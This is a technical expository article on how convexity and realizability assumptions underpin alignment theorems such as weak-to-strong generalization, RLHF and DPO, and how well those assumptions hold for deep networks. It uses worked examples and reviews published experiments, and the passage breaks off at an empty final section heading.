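# Convexity and realizability assumptions in alignment theorems, and how they fare for deep networks

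## What the theorems assume about the model being trained

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. A typical theorem in the field might guarantee that a large model trained on the judgments of a weaker supervisor will beat that supervisor, or that a model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers will end up with the reward those people had in mind. Two conditions recur in these theorems. Realizability means that the right answer is among the functions that training can choose. Convexity means, roughly, that the average of two permitted things is also permitted. Today's AI systems are deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple units and have billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Both conditions are doubtful for such networks, so how much of a guarantee still holds depends on which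 conditions its proof uses, and at which step.

### Fitting a line to a curve

Suppose the data come from the curve y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and someone fits a straight line to them. The hypothesis class, the set of functions training can choose from, is the set of all straight lines. The loss measures how badly a function fits, here by the squared gap between line and curve, averaged over x. The exact minimizer, the line with the lowest loss, is y = x − 1/6, with a loss of 1/180. It is 1/6 too low at both ends and 1/12 too high in the middle. Neither more data nor a better fitting procedure can improve it, because the class is misspecified, meaning it doesn't contain the target curve. Adding a squared term expands the class to every function a + bx + cx², which includes the target. The problem is then realizable, and the exact minimizer is the curve itself, with a loss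 of zero.

Misspecification also makes the best fit depend on which inputs are sampled. If x runs only from 0 to 1/2 instead of from 0 to 1, the best line for the curve y = x² becomes y = x/2 − 1/24, which is half as steep, even though the curve is the same. If the class includes the squared term, the best fit is x² on either range.

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, defines realizability as the existence of a member of the class whose true error is zero. Its first theorem uses this assumption only to ensure that a learner that minimizes error on the sample gets that error down to zero. The learner can then fail only by picking a bad function that has zero error on the sample. A function whose true error exceeds ε has zero error on m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. For a finite class of N functions, log(N/δ)/ε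 examples are therefore enough to keep the true error below ε with probability 1 − δ. Without realizability, the guarantee is only that the learner's true error comes within ε of that of the best member of the class, however high that is.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, expresses the same point as a sum. A trained model's excess error is its shortfall against the best member of the class plus that member's shortfall against the ideal predictor. Data and optimization reduce only the first shortfall. Zhao treats realizability as a clean mathematical starting point for deep learning and misspecification as the more common case.

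### Three things called convex

Convexity is always about averages, but different theorems average different things.

When a training objective is convex in the model's weights, the loss at the average of any two settings of the weights is at most the average of their two losses. Every local minimum of such a loss is global, so a procedure that keeps lowering the loss cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

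*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) assumes a convex class of functions for a strong model that learns from a weak model's labels. A class is convex if, for any two functions f and g in it and any λ between 0 and 1, it also contains the function λf + (1 − λ)g. The individual functions do not have to be convex themselves. All linear functions of a fixed set of inputs form a convex class, so the assumption holds for a common kind of fine-tuning that changes only a network's last linear layer. Proofs use the assumption to ensure that projection, the step from a given function to the nearest member of the class, behaves well.

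Sets of strategies or probability distributions can also be convex. A player who can choose between two strategies can also toss a coin to decide between them, so the set of all such randomized strategies is convex. The average of two probability distributions over the same outcomes is also a distribution. Theorems about debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, use this kind of convexity.

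Even a very small model can have a convex training loss while the class of functions it can represent is not convex. Logistic regression predicts the probability of a "yes" as σ(wx + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve. Its usual training loss, the cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label), is convex in w and b, but the class of logistic curves is not convex. For example, the average of the steep curves σ(4(x + 2)) and σ(4(x − 2)) climbs to about one half, stays nearly flat, and climbs again: it is 0.5 at x = 0, 0.509 at x = 1 and 0.991 at x = 3. A logistic curve through the first two of those values would reach only 0.527 at x = 3, so the average is not a logistic curve. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) notes that this affects classifiers built by putting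 a logistic layer on top of a large model, because the probabilities σ produces do not form a convex class even though the linear scores do.

The loss can also be nonconvex in the weights when the function class is convex. For example, the functions f(x) = uvx, with two weights u and v, are all the lines through the origin, which form a convex class. If the target is f(x) = x, the settings u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 both fit perfectly, but their average, u = v = 0, predicts zero everywhere, so its loss is higher.

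### Networks with a hidden layer

Most neural networks have neither a convex objective nor a convex class. The objective fails for a simple reason. A hidden unit is an intermediate unit between input and output, and the order of the units within a layer makes no difference to what the network computes. Consider a network with two hidden units,

f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x),

and the target |x|. The setting (w₁, w₂) = (1, −1) fits exactly. So does (−1, 1), which is the same network with its hidden units swapped. The average of the two is (0, 0), a network whose output is always zero. With x spread evenly between −1 and 1, the squared loss goes from 0 at either setting to 1/3 halfway between them. A convex loss could not rise there at all.

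Larger networks have a great many such copies. If the units within each layer all differ, the number of equivalent settings is the product of the factorials of the hidden layers' widths, according to *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019); two layers of ten units already give about 13 trillion. The rise in loss along the straight path between two settings is called the loss barrier. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) report that this barrier tends to be high between permuted copies of a trained network. Some researchers have conjectured that permutations are the only source of nonconvexity among the solutions training finds, so that the barriers would vanish once the units were in matching order. Sharma and colleagues find that the existing evidence supports only a weaker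 claim, that a good reordering exists for each pair of networks. The landscape would count as convex after reordering only if one ordering per network worked with all the others at once. Their evidence for this is still early and shows only that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider.

Averaging the outputs of two networks with n hidden units each gives a network with 2n units, which usually cannot be reduced to n. In *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) prove that the functions computable by a fixed architecture with at least one hidden layer form a convex class only if the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit) is a polynomial, which none of the common ones is. If the class were convex, it could contain no more linearly independent functions than the network has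 weights. But shifting a function sideways gives another function in the class, and for a non-polynomial activation these shifts produce infinitely many linearly independent functions. For several standard activations, including the widely used ReLU, max(0, z), the class is not even approximately convex, because for any tolerance, some weighted average of networks lies further than that tolerance from every network in the class.

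Petersen and colleagues also show that an exact minimizer may not exist. A network built from smooth S-shaped units can get arbitrarily close to a sudden step by increasing a weight, but it never equals the step. The loss then approaches a value that no setting of the weights attains, and the weights grow without limit. A theorem that begins "let f be the minimizer" does not apply in that case, though bounding the weights or restating the theorem for a near-minimizer can fix this.

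### Why universal approximation is not realizability

The universal approximation theorem does not guarantee realizability for a network of fixed size. It says that for every continuous target on a bounded region and every tolerance, some network comes within that tolerance of the target, but the size of that network depends on the tolerance. In practice an engineer fixes the size first. Petersen and colleagues show that for a fixed architecture with the ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activation, there are continuous targets for which the approximation error always stays above some positive amount.

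The network size needed can be enormous. For a target with k derivatives and d inputs, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a sufficient size that grows like ε^(−d/k) as the error ε shrinks. Halving the error multiplies that size by 32 with ten inputs and two derivatives, and by about 10¹⁵ with a hundred inputs. Real targets probably need much smaller networks than the worst case. Zhao describes a classical result, Barron's theorem, under which the squared error for a favourable class of targets falls in inverse proportion to the number of hidden units, but this guarantees only a small error, not zero error.

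An approximation theorem can show that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. Mulgund and Pabbaraju checked realizability in their own experiments by training only the top layer of their strong models on the true labels, and a substantial test loss remained. Whether a small violation of realizability has only a small effect on a theorem's conclusion has to be checked for each theorem separately.

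### Policies, rewards and preferences

Many alignment theorems treat a language model as a policy: a rule π that assigns to each prompt x a probability π(y|x) for every possible response y. A reward model is a function r(x, y) that scores how good a response is. People find it easier to compare two responses than to put a number on one, so researchers usually fit the reward model to comparisons. For that they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

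P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 percent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88 percent chance. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 5 and 4 give the same probabilities as rewards of 1 and 0.

The last piece is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

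KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. For p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1), KL(p‖q) is about 0.51 and KL(q‖p) is about 0.37. When the true probabilities come first and stay fixed, cross-entropy and KL divergence differ only by a constant, so minimizing one minimizes the other. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that logistic regression loses its convex objective if the order is swapped.

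Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these pieces together in two stages. It fits a reward model to comparisons, then looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this training and β sets the price of moving away from it. Realizability now splits in two, as Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, make explicit. The true reward may or may not belong to the class of reward models, and the optimal policy may or may not belong to the class of policies. The two classes can differ a lot in capacity; Shi and colleagues cite a well-known system that paired a reward model of 6 billion weights with a policy of 175 billion.

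A proof can secure realizability for the policy by assuming that the policy is tabular, meaning that it has a separate free probability for every response to every prompt. The tabular class is convex and contains every policy, including the best one. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) identifies this assumption in the derivation of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Real language models have far too few weights to be tabular. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 pieces each, while a model with a trillion weights has only 10¹².

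The misspecified part can be the model of human behaviour rather than the network. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies methods that infer a reward from observed behaviour. All of these methods need a model of how people's preferences lead to their actions, and the usual models assume that people choose the best action with some noise. Skalse and Abate consider it practically impossible for any simple model to capture the real relationship, and a larger network does not remove the resulting error.

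The table lists the main families of theorems and their typical assumptions. Most of the theorems also assume that training finds the exact minimizer or the best policy. Theories of gradient training are the exception, because they are meant to prove that training reaches a good solution.

| Theorem family | Convexity | Realizability | Purpose in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Convex class of functions for the strong model | The true labelling function is in that class | The strong model's error falls below its supervisor's by at least their disagreement |
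| Reward learning | Usually none | The model of human choice is correct | Behaviour or comparisons determine the reward, up to harmless changes |
| Two-stage RLHF | Usually none | The true reward is in the reward class and the optimal policy in the policy class | The final policy is optimal |
| DPO | None beyond what a tabular class brings | The optimal policy is in the policy class | One-stage training reaches the same policy as two-stage RLHF |
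| Safety constraints | Convex set of policies | Some available policy satisfies the constraints | Penalties for violations can replace hard constraints |
| Debate | Convex set of randomized strategies | The debater can actually play the honest strategy | A stable pair of strategies exists, and honesty does well in it |
| Bayesian oversight | Usually none | The true hypothesis has nonzero prior probability | Evidence cannot rule out the truth, which allows a bound on risk |
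| Gradient training | Convex objective | Usually none | Downhill steps approach the lowest loss |

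## What convexity and realizability each buy: the projection inequality

Training on imperfect labels amounts to projecting them onto the hypothesis class, which means picking the member closest to the labels. Under squared error, if the class is convex and contains the truth, an inequality from geometry guarantees that this member is closer to the truth than the labels are. The inequality's proof shows what each assumption contributes.

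### The inequality and its proof

Let d(f, g) be the squared difference between two functions f and g, averaged over inputs. Let w be the function that supplies the labels, g the true target, and p the projection of w onto the class, as measured by d. If the class is convex and contains g, then

d(w, g) ≥ d(p, g) + d(p, w).

The left side is the error of the labels. The right side is the sum of the trained model's error and its remaining disagreement with the labels. The model's error is therefore lower than the labels' error by at least the size of that disagreement. Charikar and colleagues use this to guarantee that a strong model beats its weak supervisor.

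To prove it, write g − w as (g − p) + (p − w) and expand the square:

d(w, g) = d(p, g) + d(p, w) + 2E[(g − p)(p − w)],

where E is the average over inputs. This is plain algebra and needs no assumptions. What remains is to show that the last term is not negative. Take a step from p towards g, to the function p_t = p + t(g − p) with t between 0 and 1. Its distance from the labels is

d(p_t, w) = d(p, w) + 2t E[(g − p)(p − w)] + t² d(p, g).

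Realizability puts g, the far end of the segment, in the class, and convexity then puts every p_t in the class. Since p is the member of the class closest to w, no p_t can be closer, so the last two terms sum to at least zero. Dividing them by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves 2E[(g − p)(p − w)] ≥ 0, which completes the proof.

Geometrically, the angle at p between the directions to w and to g is at least a right angle. If the class consists of all linear combinations of some fixed functions, one can step from p away from g as well as towards it, so the last term is exactly zero. The inequality then becomes the Pythagorean theorem, as Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015) point out in *Learning with Square Loss*. Straight lines form such a class. In the earlier fit of a line to y = x², with x between 0 and 1, suppose the curve supplies the labels but the truth is the line y = x. The labels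 then have an error of 1/30. The fitted line has an error of 1/36 and disagrees with the labels by 1/180, which add up to 1/30.

The projection inequality also holds for losses other than squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju use a version for Bregman divergences, a family of loss functions that measure the gap between a convex function and its tangent. For KL divergence, which belongs to this family, the inequality is KL(g‖w) ≥ KL(g‖p) + KL(p‖w), where p minimizes KL(p‖w) over a convex class containing g. DPO also projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that its policy class can encode, but that set is generally not convex, so the inequality is not guaranteed.

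### Dropping one assumption at a time

The simplest models output a single number whatever the input, so that d is just a squared difference.

Suppose the class is {0, 3}, the target is 0 and the label is 1.6. The problem is realizable, but the class is not convex. The label is 1.4 away from 3 and 1.6 away from 0, so the projection is 3, with a squared error of 9. The inequality would allow at most 2.56 − 1.96 = 0.60. The proof fails because it requires the segment between 3 and 0 to be in the class. A small step from 3 towards 0 would bring the model closer to the label, but the class contains nothing between the two. If the class were the whole interval from 0 to 3, the projection would be 1.6, with the same error as the label.

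Now let the class be the interval [2, 3], the target 0 and the label 1. The class is convex, but the target lies outside it, and the segment from the projection, 2, to the target leaves the class immediately. The label's error and the disagreement are both 1, so the inequality would require the projection's error to be 0, but it is 4. This is the smallest error possible in the class, since 2 is the member nearest to the target, yet training on the label has still produced four times the label's error.

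The inequality can fail by a sizable margin even when the target is only just outside the class. If the class is still [2, 3] and the label is still 1, but the target moves to 1.9, the nearest member has a squared error of only 0.01. The label's error is 0.81, while the model's error and the disagreement add up to 1.01, so the inequality fails by 0.20, twenty times the squared distance from target to class. In general, the shortfall can grow like √ε when the best member has an error of ε, and the version of the theorem that Charikar and colleagues prove without realizability includes an extra term of that order.

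Convexity is useful even without realizability, because it makes projection stable. Projecting two functions onto a convex class never moves them further apart. With the non-convex class {0, 3}, a label of 1.49 projects to the model 0 and a label of 1.51 projects to the model 3. This instability also slows learning from a finite sample.

### Fast and slow rates

Agnostic learning drops the assumption that the class contains the target. It judges a learner by its excess error, which is the learner's error minus that of the best member of the class. How fast the excess error falls with the number of examples n greatly affects how many examples are needed. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess error of 0.01 takes about 100 examples at a rate of 1/n and about 10,000 at a rate of 1/√n.

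Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in the 1970s that a classifier's excess error shrinks at the fast rate of 1/n, where n is the number of examples, in the realizable case, but that the general guarantee otherwise is only the slow rate of 1/√n. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998), in *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*, found that convexity of the class can replace realizability under squared error. If the class is convex and has limited capacity, about 1/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the excess error down to ε. If the class is nonconvex, any learner that must output a member of the class needs at least on the order of 1/ε² examples.

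The projection inequality explains the fast rate. Let w now be the average label at each input, and let f* be the best member of the class, which is the projection of w. For any other member f, the inequality (with f in the place of g) gives

excess error of f = d(w, f) − d(w, f*) ≥ d(f, f*).

Only convexity is needed. The true target does not have to be in the class, because f replaces it and f is a member by definition.

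A learner picks f over f* when f has the lower loss on the sample. On n examples, the measured difference between their losses differs from the true difference by about √(d(f, f*)/n), times a constant that depends on the range of the labels. If f has an excess error of r, convexity ensures that d(f, f*) is at most r, so the noise is at most about √(r/n). Noise of that size can outweigh the excess error only if r is at most of order 1/n. Without convexity, f can be almost as good as f* and still be far from it. The noise then stays near 1/√n, so the learner can pick an f whose excess error is also of that order.

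The class {0, 3} illustrates the slow rate. If the labels are normally distributed with a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1, the best member is 0, and choosing 3 instead gives an excess of 0.6. The learner chooses 3 whenever its sample average is above 1.5, which happens 16 percent of the time with 100 examples, so the expected excess is about 0.095. With 10,000 examples and a mean of 1.49, the learner still chooses 3 with a probability of 16 percent, but the excess from doing so is 0.06. The expected excess is then about 0.0095, only ten times smaller with a hundred times the data. A learner that can choose any number from 0 to 3 has an expected excess over its own best choice of 0.01 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

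This result depends on moving the mean. If the mean stays at 1.4, the learner with 10,000 examples almost never chooses 3. Mendelson (2008), in *Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm*, proves that this pattern holds generally for learners that minimize error on the sample. He starts from a target with two best approximations in the class and shifts it towards one of them by order 1/√n. The shifted target has a unique best approximation, but a sample of size n is too small to identify it reliably. Each shifted target, held fixed as the sample grows, eventually allows much faster learning if the class is small enough, so the slow rate is a limit on what one can guarantee for all targets at once.

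In *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes* (2002), Mendelson and Williamson identified a gap in the proof of the 1998 lower bound and showed that nonconvex classes allow fast learning for "most" targets. The faulty step was the claim that every nonconvex class has a bounded target with two best approximations. In their published correction, Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (2008) were able to prove this claim only for finite-dimensional classes. The lower bound still holds for any class whose restriction to some finite set of inputs remains nonconvex after adding its limit points. That includes all the examples in the original paper, among them sums of a fixed number of weighted step functions, which are neural networks with one hidden layer.

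### Convexity only where it matters

Later work replaces convexity of the whole class with a condition on the class, the loss and the data together. van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, call theirs the central condition. It requires a member f* and a constant η > 0 such that every member f satisfies

E[exp(η(loss of f* − loss of f))] ≤ 1.

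The exponential gives heavy weight to examples on which f beats f* by a wide margin, so no f may do this too often.

For models that output probabilities, with negative log probability as the loss, the condition with η = 1 reads E[f/f*] ≤ 1. Either convexity or realizability is enough to satisfy it. If the class contains the true distribution, f* is that distribution, and the average of f/f* under it is the sum of f's probabilities, which is 1. If the class is convex but misspecified, the segment argument applies again: a small step from f* towards f changes the expected loss at the rate 1 − E[f/f*], which cannot be negative because f* has the lowest loss in the class. The guarantee that a model beats its labels needs both assumptions because it compares the model with the truth, whereas this condition compares it with the best member of the class.

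A class that is neither convex nor realizable can still satisfy the projection inequality. With log loss, it is enough that no mixture of members predicts better than the best single member, and van Erven and colleagues extend this to squared error on a bounded range. They describe such a class as convex in the direction facing the data. For example, the class {0, 3} qualifies if the average label is −1, because 0 is then the best choice even from the whole interval from 0 to 3. The gap between 0 and 3 matters only if the average label falls inside it. Bayesian learning can also fail in that case, since a mixture over the class may predict better than every member without settling on the best one.

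Mehta and Williamson (2014), in *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates*, put numbers on this. If a finite class of N functions satisfies the condition and losses lie between 0 and V, a learner that minimizes error on the sample has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an excess error of at most

6 max(V, 1/η) · (log N + log(1/δ)) / n.

The shape of the class affects the bound only through η. For the class {0, 3} and the normal labels above, the largest η that works is (1.5 − m)/3, where m is the mean label. That is 0.5 for m = 0, but only 0.033 for m = 1.4 and 0.0033 for m = 1.49. Normal labels violate the theorem's requirement of bounded losses, but the scaling is still right. When m = 1.5 − 1/√n, the factor 1/(ηn) is 3/√n, which is the slow rate again. Mehta and Williamson also prove a partial converse. If the condition fails even after removing all members close to f*, the class must contain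 a second minimizer far from f*.

This is more encouraging for deep networks than the 1998 result because it does not require the whole class to be convex. But it is hard to check, since one would have to know whether some average of networks predicts the data better than the best single network of the same size. People often average several trained networks to improve accuracy, which suggests that such an average often does.

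### Predicting with an average

The slow rate applies to learners that output a member of the class. An improper learner can output a predictor outside the class, usually an average of members, but is still compared with the best single member. If the class is {0, 3} and the labels average 1.49, the best member is 0, whose squared distance from that mean is 2.22. Averaging the two members gives 1.5, whose squared distance is 0.0001.

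The obvious way to make a class convex is to replace it with its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its members. The hull of a simple class can be very rich, so learning over it can require many examples. For a class of limited capacity, Lee and colleagues give an upper bound of about 1/ε² examples, up to a logarithmic factor. This is no worse than their lower bound for the nonconvex class, and the hull may fit the target better, but learning over the hull loses the fast rate.

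Averaging candidate predictors can give a lower error bound than selecting one. Choosing the one of M candidates with the lowest error on a sample of n examples cannot guarantee an expected excess error below the order of √(log M/n), according to *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010). A progressive mixture reduces this to the order of log M/n. It weights each candidate by the exponential of minus a multiple of its accumulated loss, recomputes the weights after every example, and averages all the resulting predictors. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the two rates are about 0.026 and 0.0007, ignoring constants.

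*Deviation optimal learning using greedy Q-aggregation* (2012) describes a less obvious weakness of the progressive mixture. The mixture's excess error is small on average but can be much larger on an unlucky sample. In a known example, the rate is 1/n in expectation but only about 1/√n with high probability. *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning* (2016) fixes this by running the mixture on K separate samples. At least one run is then good with probability 1 − e^(−K), which is over 99 percent for K = 5, and a final step learns weights for the K results.

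The statistician Jean-Yves Audibert's star algorithm avoids the problem in two steps. It finds the member with the lowest error on the sample, then outputs the best point on any straight segment from that member to another. The result is a weighted average of at most two members. For {0, 3} and a sample average of 1.4, the algorithm first picks 0, then moves along the segment towards 3 and stops at 1.4. If the class is convex, the segments already lie inside it, so the output is the ordinary minimizer.

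Liang and colleagues showed that the star algorithm restores a weakened projection inequality for any class, and Vijaykumar (2021), in *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation*, improved the constant from 1/18 to 1/9. In the notation used above, with p as the algorithm's output and g any member of the class,

d(w, g) ≥ d(p, g)/9 + d(p, w).

In a convex class, the proof follows the straight line from p to g. In a nonconvex class that line may be unavailable, but Vijaykumar shows that a path of at most three line segments can replace it. One of these segments must cover at least a third of the distance from p to g, and squaring that third gives the factor of 1/9.

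A constant factor of nine is harmless for learning rates, but it matters a great deal for a guarantee that a model beats its labels. Rearranged, the weakened inequality bounds the model's error by nine times the difference between the labels' error and the disagreement, which guarantees an improvement only if the disagreement exceeds eight ninths of the labels' error. Averaging two members therefore restores the rate but only part of the guarantee. It doesn't help at all for the class [2, 3] with its target at 0, because that class already contains all its averages.

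Logistic regression is a small model whose class of probability curves is nonconvex, and standard procedures do not reach the fast rate for it. Vijaykumar proves that a regularized star algorithm does, by averaging at most two logistic predictors. Its excess error is of order kq/n, up to logarithms, for k categories and q input features. He does not guarantee that the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

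With deep networks, computation is a greater obstacle, because both steps of the star algorithm require exact minimizers of a nonconvex loss. *Star algorithm for NN ensembling* (2022) adapts the method to averages of several networks and proves a fast rate for sparse networks of a fixed architecture. *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (2026) makes a more modest use of the algorithm, applying it to a set of M predictors built from already trained networks, with different foundation-model checkpoints or kinds of input. The guarantee has an error term of order log M/n and doesn't require convexity, but the set must be fixed without looking at the data used for the averaging. The guarantee is also only relative to the best predictor in the set, which may itself be poor.

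## Weak-to-strong generalization: a theorem whose assumptions were tested

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study in advance how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, by putting a small model in the human's place. They trained a weak model, at about the level of the 2019 language model GPT-2, on a task with correct labels. The weak model then labelled new examples, and a much stronger model, at about the level of GPT-4, learned from those labels without seeing the correct ones. The strong model usually outperformed its supervisor rather than just copying its mistakes, and closed a substantial part of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. They called this weak-to-strong generalization. They also noticed that the strong model tended to gain more when it disagreed more with the weak labels.

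### Gain is at least misfit

Charikar and colleagues turned that observation into a theorem. They split each model into a representation, which is the list of numbers the network computes from an input just before its last layer, and a head, which is usually a linear function of those numbers. The representation comes from pretraining, the initial training on a large body of general data, and then stays fixed. Only the head is trained on the new task.

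As before, let w be the weak model, g the truth, p the strong model after training on the weak labels, and d the average squared difference. The misfit is d(p, w), the disagreement that remains between the strong model and its labels. The gain is d(w, g) − d(p, g), the drop in true error from supervisor to student. The theorem is that

gain ≥ misfit

if the possible heads form a convex class, some head on the strong model's representation computes g exactly, and training finds the head closest to w over the whole distribution of inputs. This is the projection inequality, rearranged. The weak model can be any function at all.

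If w is in the strong model's class, the student matches it exactly, so misfit and gain are both zero. A student whose predictions don't depend on its labels has a large misfit but may have no gain. The theorem does not apply to that student, because it covers only students that minimize misfit within the class. If the head can be any linear function, the inequality becomes an equality, so gain and misfit should match exactly.

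A second theorem relaxes two of the assumptions. Suppose the best head has a true error of ε, and the student trains on n examples. If all outputs are bounded, then with probability 1 − δ

gain ≥ misfit − O(√ε) − O((C/n)^¼) − O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼),

where C measures the capacity of the class of heads. The proof gives the first correction explicitly, and one part of it is 2√(ε · d(w, g)). With a weak error of 0.25 and ε = 0.01, that part alone is 0.1. The sampling terms shrink slowly too, since halving them takes sixteen times as many examples.

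### First tests, on regression

Charikar and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data, using a random five-layer network as the true representation. They pretrained a two-layer weak model and an eight-layer strong model on ten tasks, so that each learned its own representation, and then ran the weak-to-strong procedure on 100 new tasks. Gain and misfit were nearly equal, as the theory predicts for linear heads. This held both when the strong model had only an approximate representation and when it was given the true one, which makes the problem realizable.

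They also predicted properties of molecules, such as solubility. The strong model was a 12-layer transformer pretrained on molecules, and the weak models were two-layer transformers of eight different widths. The plots again show gain rising with misfit. If gain is at least misfit, as the exact inequality requires, the student's true error can be at most the weak model's error minus the misfit. The average error exceeded this limit for all 24 combinations of dataset and weak model. On the Lipop dataset, with the widest weak model, the limit was 0.90 and the measured error was 1.07. On ESOL, the limit was −0.89, which no squared error can satisfy, and the measured error was 1.39. Charikar and colleagues take the negative limits as a sign that the correction terms are not negligible.

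The limit was still useful for choosing a supervisor. The weak model with the lowest limit produced the best student on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv, its student had an error of 5.00, while another weak model's student had an error of 3.84.

For this theorem, a "strong" model is one whose representation can express the answer, and a bigger network may not qualify. In another experiment, Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining data from ten tasks of 2,000 examples to five tasks of 250, and the eight-layer network learned a worse representation than the two-layer one. After training on the two-layer network's labels, the eight-layer network performed worse than the two-layer one by about the size of the misfit.

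They also made the class non-convex by passing the linear head's output through a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function, and gain still tracked misfit on the synthetic tasks. This is consistent with the theorem, because convexity of the whole class is sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses it only to keep the straight path from the student towards the truth inside the class.

### From squared error to classification

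Most of the tasks Burns and colleagues studied were classification tasks, where models output probabilities and the usual loss is cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the theorem to any Bregman divergence, using the more general form of the projection inequality. With KL divergence, the student's cross-entropy is lower than the supervisor's by at least KL(p‖w), provided that training minimizes KL(p‖w). Standard training minimizes the reverse, KL(w‖p).

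The theorem still requires a convex class, which logistic heads do not form. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student use a weighted average of k logistic heads on the same frozen representation,

p(x) = λ₁σ₁(x) + … + λₖσₖ(x),

where training chooses both the heads and their weights. If k could grow without limit, these mixtures would fill out the convex hull, and the theorem would apply directly. With k heads and c categories, gain is at least misfit minus an error of order √(c/k).

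The proof samples k heads at random from the ideal mixture, which may need a very large number of heads, choosing each with probability equal to its weight. The expected value of their plain average is the ideal mixture, and its variance is proportional to 1/k. Some draw must do at least as well as the average draw, so there is a mixture of k heads whose KL divergence from the weak labels exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most a constant divided by k. By the projection inequality, the trained student is therefore also close to the ideal mixture in KL divergence. Converting this KL bound into a bound on the difference in cross-entropy introduces a square root, so 1/k becomes 1/√k.

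The proof also requires that the heads do not assign probabilities too close to zero, and its constants are large. With two categories, 100 heads, and every probability above 0.1, the main error term is 10^1.5 × √(2/400), or about 2.2. Guessing by coin toss has a cross-entropy of 0.69, so the guarantee is uninformative at that size. Bringing the term down to 0.07 would take about 100,000 heads. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that their measurements are much tighter than the theorem implies.

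This repair makes the nonconvex class of standard logistic regression nearly convex, but it also makes the convex objective nonconvex. With a single head and a weak label of one half, for example, the reversed KL divergence has a minimum at a finite score and levels off at log 2 as the score goes to plus or minus infinity. A convex function cannot level off after rising from its minimum. Gradient descent may therefore fail to find the near-minimizer that the theorem assumes.

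### Experiments with language and image models

Mulgund and Pabbaraju ran a synthetic experiment similar to the earlier one. A two-layer network again supervised an eight-layer network on 100 tasks, but these were classification tasks with 2, 10, 50 or 100 categories. The student used 100 heads. Gain and misfit were nearly equal, though the results were more scattered with 100 categories.

For language they used four datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), SciQ (science exam questions), CosmosQA (reading comprehension that needs common sense) and Amazon Polarity (positive or negative product reviews). The smallest GPT-2 model was always the supervisor. They trained its head on half of the training data with correct labels, then used it to label the other half for GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL. Each student again had 100 heads, and the results are averages over ten random starting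 points.

Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor on all four datasets. Larger students had a higher misfit and a lower test loss. Accuracy, which the theorem does not cover, never fell with student size except on BoolQ. The accuracies were lower than those of Burns and colleagues, who also fine-tuned the representation. Mulgund and Pabbaraju left out a fifth dataset from the original study, human preferences between AI responses, which was the closest to the intended use in alignment, because no model seemed to do better than chance on it.

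The image experiments used AlexNet (2012) as the supervisor and the newer ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8 as students. On both CIFAR-10 (10 categories) and ImageNet (1,000 categories), the student with the higher misfit had lower loss and higher accuracy. On ImageNet, ViT-B/8 was more accurate than Burns and colleagues had reported for the same pair of models with a single head and the standard loss.

The last experiments varied k over 1, 10, 50 and 100, using the largest student for each dataset. On every dataset except ImageNet, the excess of misfit over gain shrank as k grew, quickly at first and then hardly at all. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspect that the cause is ImageNet's 1,000 categories, since √(c/k) is still above 3 with 100 heads. With two categories, it would be 0.14. The bound for ImageNet is so loose that almost any pattern would satisfy it, so it doesn't explain the exception.

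The experiments support the trend that more misfit goes with more gain, though there were only three students per language dataset and two per image dataset. They do not support the inequality itself, because misfit was consistently larger than gain on the real datasets, when the theorem requires gain to be at least as large as misfit.

### Why misfit exceeded gain

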